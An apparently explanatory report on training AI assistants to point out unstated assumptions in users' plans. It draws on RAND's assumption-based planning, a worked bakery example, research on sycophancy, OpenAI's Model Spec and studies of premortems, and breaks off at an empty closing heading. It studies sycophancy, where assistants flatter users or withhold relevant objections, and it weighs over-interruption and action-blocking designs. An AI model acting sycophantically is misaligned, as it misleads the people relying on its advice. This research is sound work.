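# Training AI assistants to point out the assumptions a plan depends on

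## What a plan takes for granted

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language, and many of those requests concern plans. For example, someone who wants to open a shop or move abroad might describe how they mean to do it and ask the assistant to tidy up the budget or the timetable. Any such plan depends on assumptions that its author has not written down, and if one of them is wrong, the plan can fail even though the budget adds up.

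Two bodies of work that developed separately bear on whether training can make an assistant point out expectations of this kind, instead of polishing whatever plan it receives. One is about planning, and some of its most useful vocabulary comes from studies for the US Army. The other is about how companies train assistants and why those assistants so often agree with the user.

In an invented example, a bakery owner wants to open a second shop a mile from the first and has signed a bank loan to pay for the ovens. The first shop earns £6,000 a month after the owner's wage. The owner expects the second to lose about £4,000 a month in its first year, including loan repayments. The first shop's profits would cover that loss and leave about £2,000 a month to spare. The plan assumes, without saying so, that the new shop will not take customers from the old one, that the bank will honour the loan,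 and that flour prices will hold steady.

### Assumptions, constraints, risks and errors

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report from the American research institute RAND, define an assumption as an assertion about the future on which an organisation's operations or plans rest. They deliberately leave out whether the assertion is true, because planners argue endlessly about which of their beliefs are facts. For example, they treat the apparent fact "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgement that could be wrong, because it rests on indirect measurement. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title keeps the idea but replaces "assertion" with "judgment or evaluation" in its second chapter, *A taxonomy of assumptions*.

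A stated constraint, unlike an assumption, is a limit that the planner has set or accepted. If the bakery owner refuses to borrow more than £80,000, an adviser should work within that figure. The two can be hard to tell apart. Dewar and colleagues describe "directed" assumptions, which a superior hands down, such as an instruction to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. This looks like a constraint, but it is still a claim about the world. The owner is in the same position if a business partner insists that the two shops serve different neighbourhoods.

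An unstated premise differs from a listed risk, which the planner has already noticed. If the owner had written "we may lose some regulars to the new shop", an adviser would have nothing to uncover, though they might still have plenty to say about what to do. An unstated premise also differs from a factual error, which is already wrong when the planner writes it down. If the owner misread the rent, someone can check the lease, but nobody can look up whether the regulars will switch shops next spring. The premise that they will stay deserves a mention even if it is reasonable and turns out to be true.

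### Two tests

James Dewar recounts that he and Morlie Levin devised the method in 1987 to solve a planning problem for the US Army. The Army wanted to know what its doctrine should look like up to 30 years ahead, and had been extrapolating trends to work this out. Extrapolation became much less appealing after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

The first test Dewar and colleagues apply is to suppose that an assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. In 1993 they called an assumption that passes this test "important", but warned that they did not mean the word in its usual sense. By 2002 Dewar had replaced it with "load-bearing", a builder's word for a wall that holds up the floor above. The Army's doctrine shows why the first label could mislead. The Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and had spent a great deal of money preparing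 to do so. That assumption fails the test, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone in some conflict. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would work in battle. That assumption passes, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they didn't.

In the same exercise, Dewar and colleagues agreed with the doctrine's writers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the nine that the 1993 report prints as examples, only the implicit ones arguably passed the negation test. This is a single case, judged by the people who invented the test, but the pattern makes some sense because planners write down the assumptions they have thought about, and those are less likely to surprise them.

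The second test is vulnerability. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, which is the furthest date the plan considers. The test needs a horizon because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough period. The event only has to be plausible, so the planner doesn't need to predict what will happen. For example, the Army's plans once assumed large forces stationed in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for that to end, including a European request to leave, a change in American public opinion, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The last of these happened, though planners would not have ranked it the likeliest.

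Dewar and colleagues looked for such events by asking 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army was now for. A question such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman revealed a change the person thought possible. The team then matched the questions against the plan's assumptions, looking for changes that would break an assumption, and kept four pairs for the next step. They had no systematic procedure for the matching and called it a creative process. Matching is also the part of the job an assistant would most need to do well.

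The two tests sort the bakery's premises quite differently:

- **Customers.** Say the first shop sells £40,000 of goods a month and a tenth of that moves to the new shop. After savings on ingredients, the lost £4,000 of sales might cost £2,400 in profit. The first shop now earns £3,600, which no longer covers the second shop's £4,000 loss. The new shop can hit its sales forecast exactly and the plan still fails, because some of those sales already belonged to the owner. With the shops a mile apart, this could easily happen within a year. The premise is load-bearing and vulnerable.
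- **The loan.** Without the money there are no ovens and no second shop, so the premise is load-bearing. But banks seldom walk away from a signed agreement, and it is hardly vulnerable.
- **Flour.** Prices move all the time. If the two shops spend £3,000 a month on flour and the price rises by a fifth, the owner pays £600 more and still has £1,400 to spare. The premise is vulnerable and minor.

An adviser who warned only about flour would be right about the uncertainty and of almost no use to the owner.

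When a list of assumptions grows too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, roughly the importance of an assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails within the plan's horizon. They are wary of this formula because cutting assumptions early means trusting the probabilities, which would have made the end of the Soviet threat an obvious candidate for deletion. A high risk score also doesn't guarantee a high value of information, which is how much learning the answer would improve the decision.

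### From an assumption to an action

The first two of the method's five steps apply these tests: planners list the assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the other three, they choose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for those assumptions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is weakening. For the bakery, it might be a drop of more than 5% in the first shop's Saturday takings in the month after the opening. A shaping action is meant to make the assumption hold, such as choosing a site further away. A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as negotiating a lease that the owner can leave after a year. Dewar gives the example of someone with a dinner reservation and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. Planners can take the last three steps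 in any order once they have finished the second.

Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how well the method works, because surprises that never happened are hard to count, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000 the RAND team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume the boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. By Dewar's account, a typical application uncovers at least one or two important hidden assumptions.

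This is testimony from the method's inventors, with no comparison group of planners who didn't use it. Better evidence exists for some related exercises, such as the premortem, in which planners imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Whether or not the method works, the two tests are useful for defining what a good objection to a plan would have to identify, whoever makes it.

### Why planners miss them

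Dewar stresses familiarity most as the reason assumptions go unnoticed. When an organisation's plan succeeds, the assumptions behind it become routine, until nobody remembers making them. Some can no longer be challenged because everyone shares them. The bakery owner has run one shop for years, so "our customers" has always meant one group of people in one place.

Planning also creates new assumptions. Dewar's example is a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. This strategy depends on equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years. Neither was part of the original problem, and the company may overlook both in its enthusiasm for the solution. The bakery's weakest premise, that a second shop would not take customers from the first, likewise arose only when the owner planned to open one.

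Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when similar projects have overrun before. Planners base their forecast on the steps of the project in front of them, each of which looks manageable, and give little weight to how comparable projects went. The bakery owner pictures the lease, the ovens and the opening day, but does not ask how second shops usually fare, and so misses any assumption that only the answer would reveal.

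Dewar and colleagues distinguish unrecognised assumptions from suppressed ones, which people know about but prefer not to raise. Their example of a suppressed assumption is an Army document's premise that the United States would still have a separate Army in 15 years. They also note that in the 1920s the Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, which survived only through the political skill of a few officers. An assistant has no career to protect, so it could in principle raise assumptions that a junior officer would not, but whether it does depends a good deal on its training.

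### How an assistant learns to answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it is not yet an assistant and may continue a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and afterward use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

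What the model learns then depends on where the ratings come from. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check whether the answer is right. For most other requests, developers rely on preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, chose the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. Human choices of this kind are still in use. The system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, mentions paid workers who help with "preference selection". Advice on a second bakery is rated by preference too, because no program can check, on the day of the answer, whether the regulars will stay put.

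Sycophancy is adapting an answer to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Researchers agree on this core meaning but disagree about what else counts. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models contradicting a correct answer to side with a user's error. Only 11 covered a less obvious form, in which the model proceeds without addressing a flawed premise.

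The quieter kind of sycophancy matters more for plans, and a definition that requires a factual error will miss much of it, because the bakery owner has said nothing false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy without requiring an error. Its definition has three conditions: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement. If the owner is plainly excited about the new shop, that excitement is the cue. An assistant that then praises the idea, improves the spreadsheet and never mentions the regulars could meet the other two conditions.

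Agreement is not always sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, which can include leaving out a relevant concern. They class a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. Experts are less sure whether silence is sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Subtle ways of favouring a user's position averaged 1.20, while subtle deference to the user as a person, which included leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged 0.14. Experts may therefore judge a silent assistant differently depending on whether its silence seems to favour the plan or to spare the owner's feelings.

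An assistant may give the owner a cheerful reply because it never worked out that the two shops compete for the same customers, or because its training has taught it to hold back the objection. In the first case it needs to get better at finding assumptions, and in the second it needs different incentives.

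## Four views on whether an assistant should challenge a plan

Suppose the bakery owner pastes in the plan for the second shop and asks an assistant to tidy up the budget, but doesn't ask whether the plan is any good. If the assistant has worked out that the regulars may switch shops, it could say so anyway, wait until the owner asks for criticism, or fix the budget and leave the rest to the owner. Each option has defenders. Others doubt that the assistant will have worked out anything of the kind, and ask what happens if it produces a confident list of assumptions anyway.

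These positions overlap. Someone could think that assistants should speak up about a ruinous loan and stay quiet about a holiday itinerary, but that they should not yet be trusted to tell such cases apart.

### Challenge by default

The argument for raising objections unasked is that the people who most need them don't know to ask. A business owner who has never considered that regular customers might drift to a new shop will ask for help with the budget, and an assistant that waits to be asked for criticism won't mention the risk.

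Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, makes a similar point about history in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*. A professor asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson, and it replied with a "general consensus" that he was complex and contradictory. Historians learn to ask who constructed such an account and from which sources. Sarkar wonders about curious readers without that training, who may not know to ask these questions.

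Sarkar proposes an AI that acts as a "provocateur" and criticises work instead of completing it. It should ask people questions such as "What are your assumptions and biases?" and "Is what you're doing worth doing in the first place?" Developers usually think of an assistant as moving a task along "in the direction set by the user". The bakery owner wants to open a second shop a mile away, and an assistant that only tidied the budget would help them open it sooner without questioning the plan.

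Researchers who study the narrower problem of how models handle faulty questions reach a similar conclusion. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) want models to "evolve from passive responders into active evaluators". One of their examples is a puzzle that asks how many of a library's 50 books are in Spanish. It says that 10% of the books are in German and, a few lines later, that 20% are, so the question has no answer. Li and colleagues argue that a model wastes effort and risks misleading people when it picks one figure and answers without mentioning the contradiction. Their tests suggest that most models object far more often when someone tells them to look for errors.

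Their argument applies to plans better than their definition does. They define premise critique as identifying a specific flaw in the premises the user has supplied and explaining it clearly. The bakery owner's figures don't contradict one another, and the plan never states its premise about the regulars, so the plan contains nothing to criticise under that definition.

*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) deals directly with unstated premises. Jain, an independent researcher, is concerned with decisions where people dispute the goals, results arrive late and changing course is hard. The danger, in Jain's view, is "fluent agreement without calibrated judgment". Jain proposes keeping a record, outside the conversation, of the premises that justify an action. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected, and it becomes committed only when the evidence meets a standard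 the user has accepted. Before a consequential step, the software checks every premise the step depends on. If any is still draft or contested, the software blocks the step unless the user overrides the block and the record notes the risk.

For the bakery, the step might be signing the lease. The premise that the bank will lend is committed because the owner has a signed agreement, but the premise that the regulars will keep using the first shop is still a draft. The assistant would show the owner only the draft premise, what changes if it is false, and an easy way to check it. On the earlier figures, the £2,000 a month to spare disappears once about 8% of the first shop's sales move to the second. The owner could spend a week asking customers which shop they would use.

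Jain thinks an assistant should raise a premise only when the answer could change the decision and is worth more than the interruption, because "indiscriminate challenge is also costly". Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a tenth of the first shop's sales move to the second. That would cost the owner £2,400 a month in profit, or £28,800 over the first year, so the expected loss is £7,200. If an early warning let the owner avoid a tenth of that loss, by finding another site or an easier lease, it would be worth £720 on average and take perhaps a minute to read. A warning about flour would take just as long to read, but the owner would go ahead whatever the answer was.

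That comparison is the best argument for challenging a plan unprompted, but it depends on the assistant choosing the right premise. Jain illustrates the design with an invented story about a physics teacher and offers predictions that others could test, so the design remains a proposal. It also blocks action, which goes well beyond mentioning a problem. A bakery owner might welcome a sentence about the regulars and still resent software that delayed the lease.

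### Challenge on request

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, share much of Sarkar's complaint but ask for a more limited change. They argue that training on people's immediate preferences produces assistants that please users in the moment, even when someone brings them a hard decision. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being and that users switch on themselves. A user would choose between a "concierge" that does the task, a "collaborator" that thinks along and a "coach" that challenges. They compare the coach to a mentor, who earns trust by being willing to tell people what they would rather not hear.

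People take criticism differently when they have asked for it. If the bakery owner picks the coach and it asks what happens to the first shop's sales, the owner has requested that kind of question. The same question in the middle of a spreadsheet job can sound like criticism of their competence. Anderson and colleagues note that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure. They propose that the coach briefly explain each objection, tying it to the user's goals or to evidence. The user could always overrule the coach or switch modes.

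A set procedure also takes a roughly predictable amount of time, so the owner can finish it before signing the lease. They might choose a premortem, or a key assumptions check, in which they would list the premises behind the plan and question each one. An assistant that objects whenever it sees a problem follows no such schedule, so the owner may first hear about the regulars after the builders have started.

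A coach that users have to switch on will probably reach only those who already have doubts. Anderson and colleagues partly recognise this. They point out that users often want the assistant to play a different role from the one it has taken, and that the right role can change mid-conversation. But they leave the default assistant as it is, and accept users' immediate preferences as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and many other productivity tasks. The bakery owner's request doesn't fit neatly into their categories, because tidying a budget is a productivity task and borrowing money to open a shop is a hard decision. An owner who sees the request as spreadsheet work won't switch on the coach.

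An assistant could narrow this gap by offering, in one sentence, to look for anything that might make the plan fail. The interruption would be short, and the owner could still decline. But an offer that gives no reason, such as "Would you like me to check your assumptions?", is easy to turn down, particularly for someone who thinks the plan is sound. A specific question, such as "What if a tenth of your regulars switch shops?", is a much stronger prompt.

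Even when a user asks an assistant to challenge a plan, the assistant may need different training to do so. Anderson and colleagues argue that if developers keep optimising the underlying model for approval, features added on top "will continually conflict with the model's incentives". An AI coach built on such a model might ask searching questions in a reassuring voice and then agree with whatever the plan's owner replied.

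### Restraint

An assistant can easily assume that someone hasn't thought about something because they haven't written it down. The owner has served the same customers for years and will have to repay the loan, while the assistant has only seen a page of text. The owner may have already allowed for losing some regulars and left it out because the bank didn't ask. Or the second shop may be for a daughter who wants to run her own business, and the owner would accept a lean year to help her.

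OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closest to an official statement of this view: "In most situations, the assistant should simply help accomplish the task at hand." OpenAI adds exceptions to this default.

People often defend restraint by appealing to autonomy. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the owner has the right to decide, even badly. Jain leaves the final commitment to the human expert, and Anderson and colleagues let the user overrule the coach. It is much harder to defend the further claim that the assistant must keep quiet to respect the owner's choice, because the owner can ignore an objection and sign the lease anyway. Anderson and colleagues contrast plain deference with "supported agency", in which the user stays in control while the assistant can challenge them or point out trade-offs. An owner who goes ahead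 knowing about the regulars has made a better-informed choice than one who doesn't know. The assistant can therefore respect the owner's autonomy and still raise an objection once, as long as it doesn't nag or withhold the budget until the owner gives a satisfactory answer.

A stronger argument against objecting is that people ask assistants for many small things, and if every request comes back with a warning, they will learn to skip the warnings, including the one about the regulars. Sarkar concedes that "A constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users" and suggests moving some of the criticism out of the chat window. A spreadsheet, for instance, could prompt people to write down the assumptions behind a projection. A small note beside the first shop's £6,000 profit, reading "assumes no sales move to the new shop", would hardly interrupt the owner.

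Criticism can also make people too cautious. A bolder version of the bakery plan might have a one-in-three chance of earning £300,000 over the life of the shop and a two-in-three chance of losing £50,000. On average it gains about £67,000. An assistant that predicted failure would be right two times in three, but an owner who could survive the loss would pass up a good bet by listening to it. Tests for load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions don't help much here, because they identify ways to fail without measuring what success would be worth. The assistant can avoid this problem by suggesting a hedge when it objects. For example, a lease that the owner can leave after a year limits the loss and keeps most of the potential gain, though the landlord may charge for it.

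It is also unclear whose opinion of the assistant counts. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy, such as giving the model a made-up persona to please or asking it "Are you sure?" None of the work they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They also found it hard to distinguish sycophancy from personalisation, which means adapting answers to a particular user. They would prefer a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers haven't asked people how they perceive the behaviour.

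They don't argue that assistants should hold back, but their criticism helps those who do. A researcher might mark an assistant down for tidying the budget without comment, while the owner sees an assistant that did what it was told. The survey by Ye and colleagues doesn't show how ordinary users would judge such a reply, because its raters were experts. The owner's opinion on the day can't settle the matter either, because they don't yet know about the regulars and might think much less of the same reply a year later.

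### Doubt about ability

All of this assumes that the assistant can find the premise that matters. If the owner asks for a full check, the assistant might list ten reasonable, well-written assumptions about things such as flour, energy bills, staff turnover, late ovens and a hygiene inspection, but miss the one about the regulars. The owner might then find nothing alarming in the list and sign the lease with more confidence than before.

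The harm depends on the gap between how good the reviewer is and how good the owner thinks it is. Suppose 30 of 100 plans contain a fatal premise, and the reviewer never wrongly reports one. If it catches 80% of the fatal premises, it misses six, and about 8% of the 76 plans that come back clean will fail. If it catches only 20%, it misses 24, and about 26% of the 94 clean plans will fail. An owner who has the worse reviewer but believes it is the better one will put a clean plan's risk at 8%, when the review has only lowered it from 30% to about 26%.

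Jain comes closest to this worry, warning that fluent recommendations can hide the premises an action depends on and leave the user to check them. Jain also anticipates the reply that a model can explain itself on demand, and answers that a free-form explanation may persuade without giving anyone a record they can audit or correct. Jain sees this as a reason to build better records. But Jain's design still relies on the assistant to propose premises and track what depends on them, so the software has nothing to block if the regulars never enter the record.

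This doubt and the case for restraint lead to different views of requested checks. Someone who favours restraint should be comfortable with a check that the owner requests. But if the model is poor at checking, a requested check may be riskier than an unprompted remark, because a full list looks complete. A single unprompted remark about the regulars doesn't suggest that everything else is fine. Sarkar describes the output of a provocateur as "fallible provocations", which give the owner something to think about without certifying the plan.

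Doubts about ability also go out of date faster than the other arguments, because a better model could remove them. The question of whether to interrupt an owner who only wanted a budget would remain.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* ranks its instructions by how easily people can override them. Users can override a "user-level" rule only by saying so explicitly, but context alone, such as a hint about what the user wants, can override a "guideline".

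In its user-level rule against sycophancy, OpenAI writes that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". When people ask for a critique, OpenAI wants the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual five-seven-five syllable pattern, and OpenAI considers it a violation to praise the poem without mentioning this. The bakery owner, however, asked for a tidier budget, not an opinion.

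The honesty rule, which is also at user level, may matter more. Under it, an assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that worked out the problem with the regulars and kept quiet would arguably break this rule, but one that never worked it out would not.

OpenAI's advice on plans that seem mistaken is only a guideline. If a conversation may be heading against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy", and once the user understands, it should respect their decision. It should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". In OpenAI's example, a user who is fed up with work asks for a resignation letter for the next day, having earlier named saving for a home and keeping a stable income as priorities. OpenAI approves of a reply that raises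 the conflict before drafting anything and disapproves of one that just writes the letter.

In that case, the user had already told the assistant about the goal that the request threatened. The bakery owner's plan seems to fit the owner's goals until someone works out that the new shop could take the old one's customers. A programming example in the same document is closer to the bakery case. A user in a chat asks the assistant to add technical labels to code that may contain a bug. OpenAI wants the assistant to add the labels, leave the suspect line unchanged, and point out the possible bug. If a developer's software sends the same code and requires only code in return, the assistant should add the labels without comment.

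In the bakery example, this would mean tidying the budget without changing the owner's figures and adding a sentence about the regulars. If the owner used a bank's planning tool that sent the budget to the assistant for formatting and displayed only the returned table, they would not see that sentence. This seems a sensible reading of what OpenAI wants. It is a compromise in which the assistant does the work, mentions the problem once and leaves the decision to the owner.

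OpenAI also asks assistants to state assumptions, but mostly the guesses they make about a request. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add a note in case they meant another Rochester. An assistant could follow this guideline faithfully by telling the bakery owner that it had treated the rent as a monthly figure, without ever mentioning the assumptions in the plan.

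OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The word "unsupported" matters for plans because it would cover the owner's belief about the regulars, which has no evidence behind it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what ChatGPT does.

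### Where the views part

No experiment can decide how much weight to give an owner's wish to be left alone. But much of the disagreement is about facts:

1. Do structured challenges improve people's plans? If premortems and similar exercises achieve little even when people run them well, there is not much reason to build them into an assistant, by default or on request.
2. What would count as a fair test of an assistant's criticism? A test that rewards only the flaws it finds will favour an assistant that objects to everything, which is the behaviour that advocates of restraint fear.
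3. Do assistants already question a weak premise when nobody asks? The more often they do, the less depends on users knowing when to request a challenge.
4. Can models find the weaknesses in a whole plan when someone does ask? Challenge on request needs them to, and a poor result would strengthen the worry about false assurance.
5. Can they tell which assumptions decide the outcome? An assistant that picks out the regulars and passes over the flour would answer much of the case for restraint.
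6. Can training make models better critics without also producing more false alarms?
7. Does training on user approval work against criticism? If it does, as Anderson and colleagues argue, a "coach" setting won't be enough on its own.
8. Do people change their plans when an assistant objects? If they ignore good objections, the interruption is wasted, and if they give in to weak ones, the assistant may talk them out of plans worth trying.

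## Do structured challenges improve people's plans?

Armies, intelligence agencies and companies had set procedures for questioning their own plans long before chatbots existed. AI assistants could copy these procedures and run them faster, but that would help little unless the procedures improve plans.

Researchers have tested several structured challenges but measured quite different things. An exercise could make the bakery owner less confident about the second shop, lengthen the owner's list of worries, improve that list, or make the business more profitable. The owner mostly cares about profit, but researchers have measured such results least often.

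### How the procedures work

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until every reason is on the list. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

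Klein expects the premortem to help in two ways. Imagining that a project has already failed should make the causes easier to think of, and naming a cause no longer sounds disloyal when the leader has asked everyone to imagine the failure. In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, someone who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The developers then mentioned a shortcut they already had but had been reluctant to bring up. An assistant working with one bakery owner has no silent colleagues to draw out, so it would have to come up with many of the reasons the plan might fail itself.

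EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes how to run a premortem. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former teammates avoid eye contact in the street. The team then writes in silence, which can take 20 minutes. It may include a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. At the end, each member can stick three notes on the risks that worry them most to produce a rough ranking.

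A key assumptions check starts from a conclusion instead of a failure. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) describe a CIA paper built around one. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, worked out what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and asked whether it had stopped being true. They also rated how confident they were in each assumption and how critical it was to the conclusion. Those two ratings come close to Dewar's tests for vulnerable and load-bearing assumptions. The check is meant to make premises visible so that people can disagree with them.

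In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to argue against a proposal regardless of what that person believes, so criticism doesn't depend on anyone having doubts or being willing to voice them. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the opponents reverse the plan's assumptions and build a rival plan on the reversed ones. For the bakery, they would assume that the new shop will take the old shop's customers and work out what the owner should do in that case.

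A red team is a separate group that looks for ways to defeat the plan, often by playing an adversary. Its members have no stake in the plan and reason from the adversary's aims. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force and sank much of the American fleet in simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. A red team can evidently find a serious weakness without persuading anyone to fix it. The evidence for red teams comes mostly from cases like this, while premortems have been tested in a small number of experiments.

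### More reasons

A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's article cites only this study, and misreports it as finding that people who picture an outcome as if it had already happened become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out the error in *The premortem*.

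If the bakery owner would normally think of ten things that could go wrong, a 30% gain means 13. The extra three might include the regulars, or they might be flour, a late oven and a wet summer. Klein's wording has nevertheless spread. EFCOG repeats it as an increase in the ability to identify risks, and *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, changes it to a 30% gain in accuracy.

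The measured gain also depends on what the exercise is compared with. Mitchell and colleagues found that certainty mattered more than whether people placed the event in the past or the future. Researchers at Michigan Technological University later compared the premortem with asking people for a worst-case scenario, which also directs attention to failure. They found no significant difference in the number of reasons with 72 participants, but the premortem produced more reasons with 82 participants and a less familiar plan.

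Premortems produce long lists of risks. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. They took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32. The contractors later graded the risks for 19 projects, rating 13% high, 81% moderate or low, and 6% force majeure (events beyond anyone's control). At those rates, a typical list of 32 contains about six serious risks, counting both high and force majeure, and the team still has to identify them.

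EFCOG also reports that 313 of the 425 risks in the projects' final registers, or 74%, came from the premortem. The premortem had an advantage because it came first, so later reviews could add only what it had missed. EFCOG had no comparable projects that skipped the exercise, and didn't report whether the 39 that used it finished on time or within budget.

### Lower confidence

Researchers have measured confidence more often than anything else. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Those students may have improved the plan, or they may have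 felt better because they had tried to fix it.

*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes two experiments with students. In the first, 53 students considered a university's plan to make everyone change their password after a security breach. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's confidence differed significantly from the control group's. In the second experiment, with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence. This is mildly encouraging for an assistant, which will usually work with one person, but an experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference.

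A much larger set of studies supports the same conclusion. For *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) recruited 2,345 people online for three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals, or guessed how many anagrams they would solve. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success.

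A related exercise has had weaker results. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). Their conference abstract gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the failed replication.

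Lower confidence is often an improvement, because people tend to start too high. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, the statements were true 57% of the time. If the bakery owner is similarly overconfident, a drop from 90% to 60% brings their estimate close to the truth, but a drop to 25% would make it about as wrong as before, only too low instead of too high.

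A fall in confidence may not mean that someone has found a flaw in their plan. In the same research, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, although the training didn't examine anybody's plan. An owner who feels less sure after a premortem may have spotted the problem with the regulars, or may just have been reminded that plans fail.

### Better reasons

David Gallop, Chris Willy and John Bischoff published the most useful test of quality in 2016. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to fit a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty scored the results blind. A risk counted as high quality only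 if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

According to Collins's summary, the premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks, suggested more effective changes, and were better at finding "black swans", which are rare and potentially catastrophic events. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could check the teams' lists against problems that the project's planners had missed. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because a team couldn't score well just by listing everything it could think of.

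The experiment was still fairly small. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each technique. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on the same research, that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests, so its advantage may not extend to everything the researchers measured.

Training may help too. Freeman and Cohen trained US Army officers to find hidden assumptions, judge how reliable they were and resolve conflicting evidence. In an experiment with 43 officers, those who had the training gave more accurate arguments about a battlefield assessment than those who hadn't. Unlike a premortem, which gives a team a procedure to follow once, the training taught a skill the officers could use on later problems.

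Gandhi and colleagues found that people who imagined failing in a premortem were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. The bakery owner might blame the imagined failure on a recession and never consider that they chose a site a mile from their own shop. But an outside cause isn't always an excuse. Someone predicting a basketball game can't control whether a player gets injured. The owner can't stop a recession either, but they can hedge against one with a shorter lease.

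### Better plans and results

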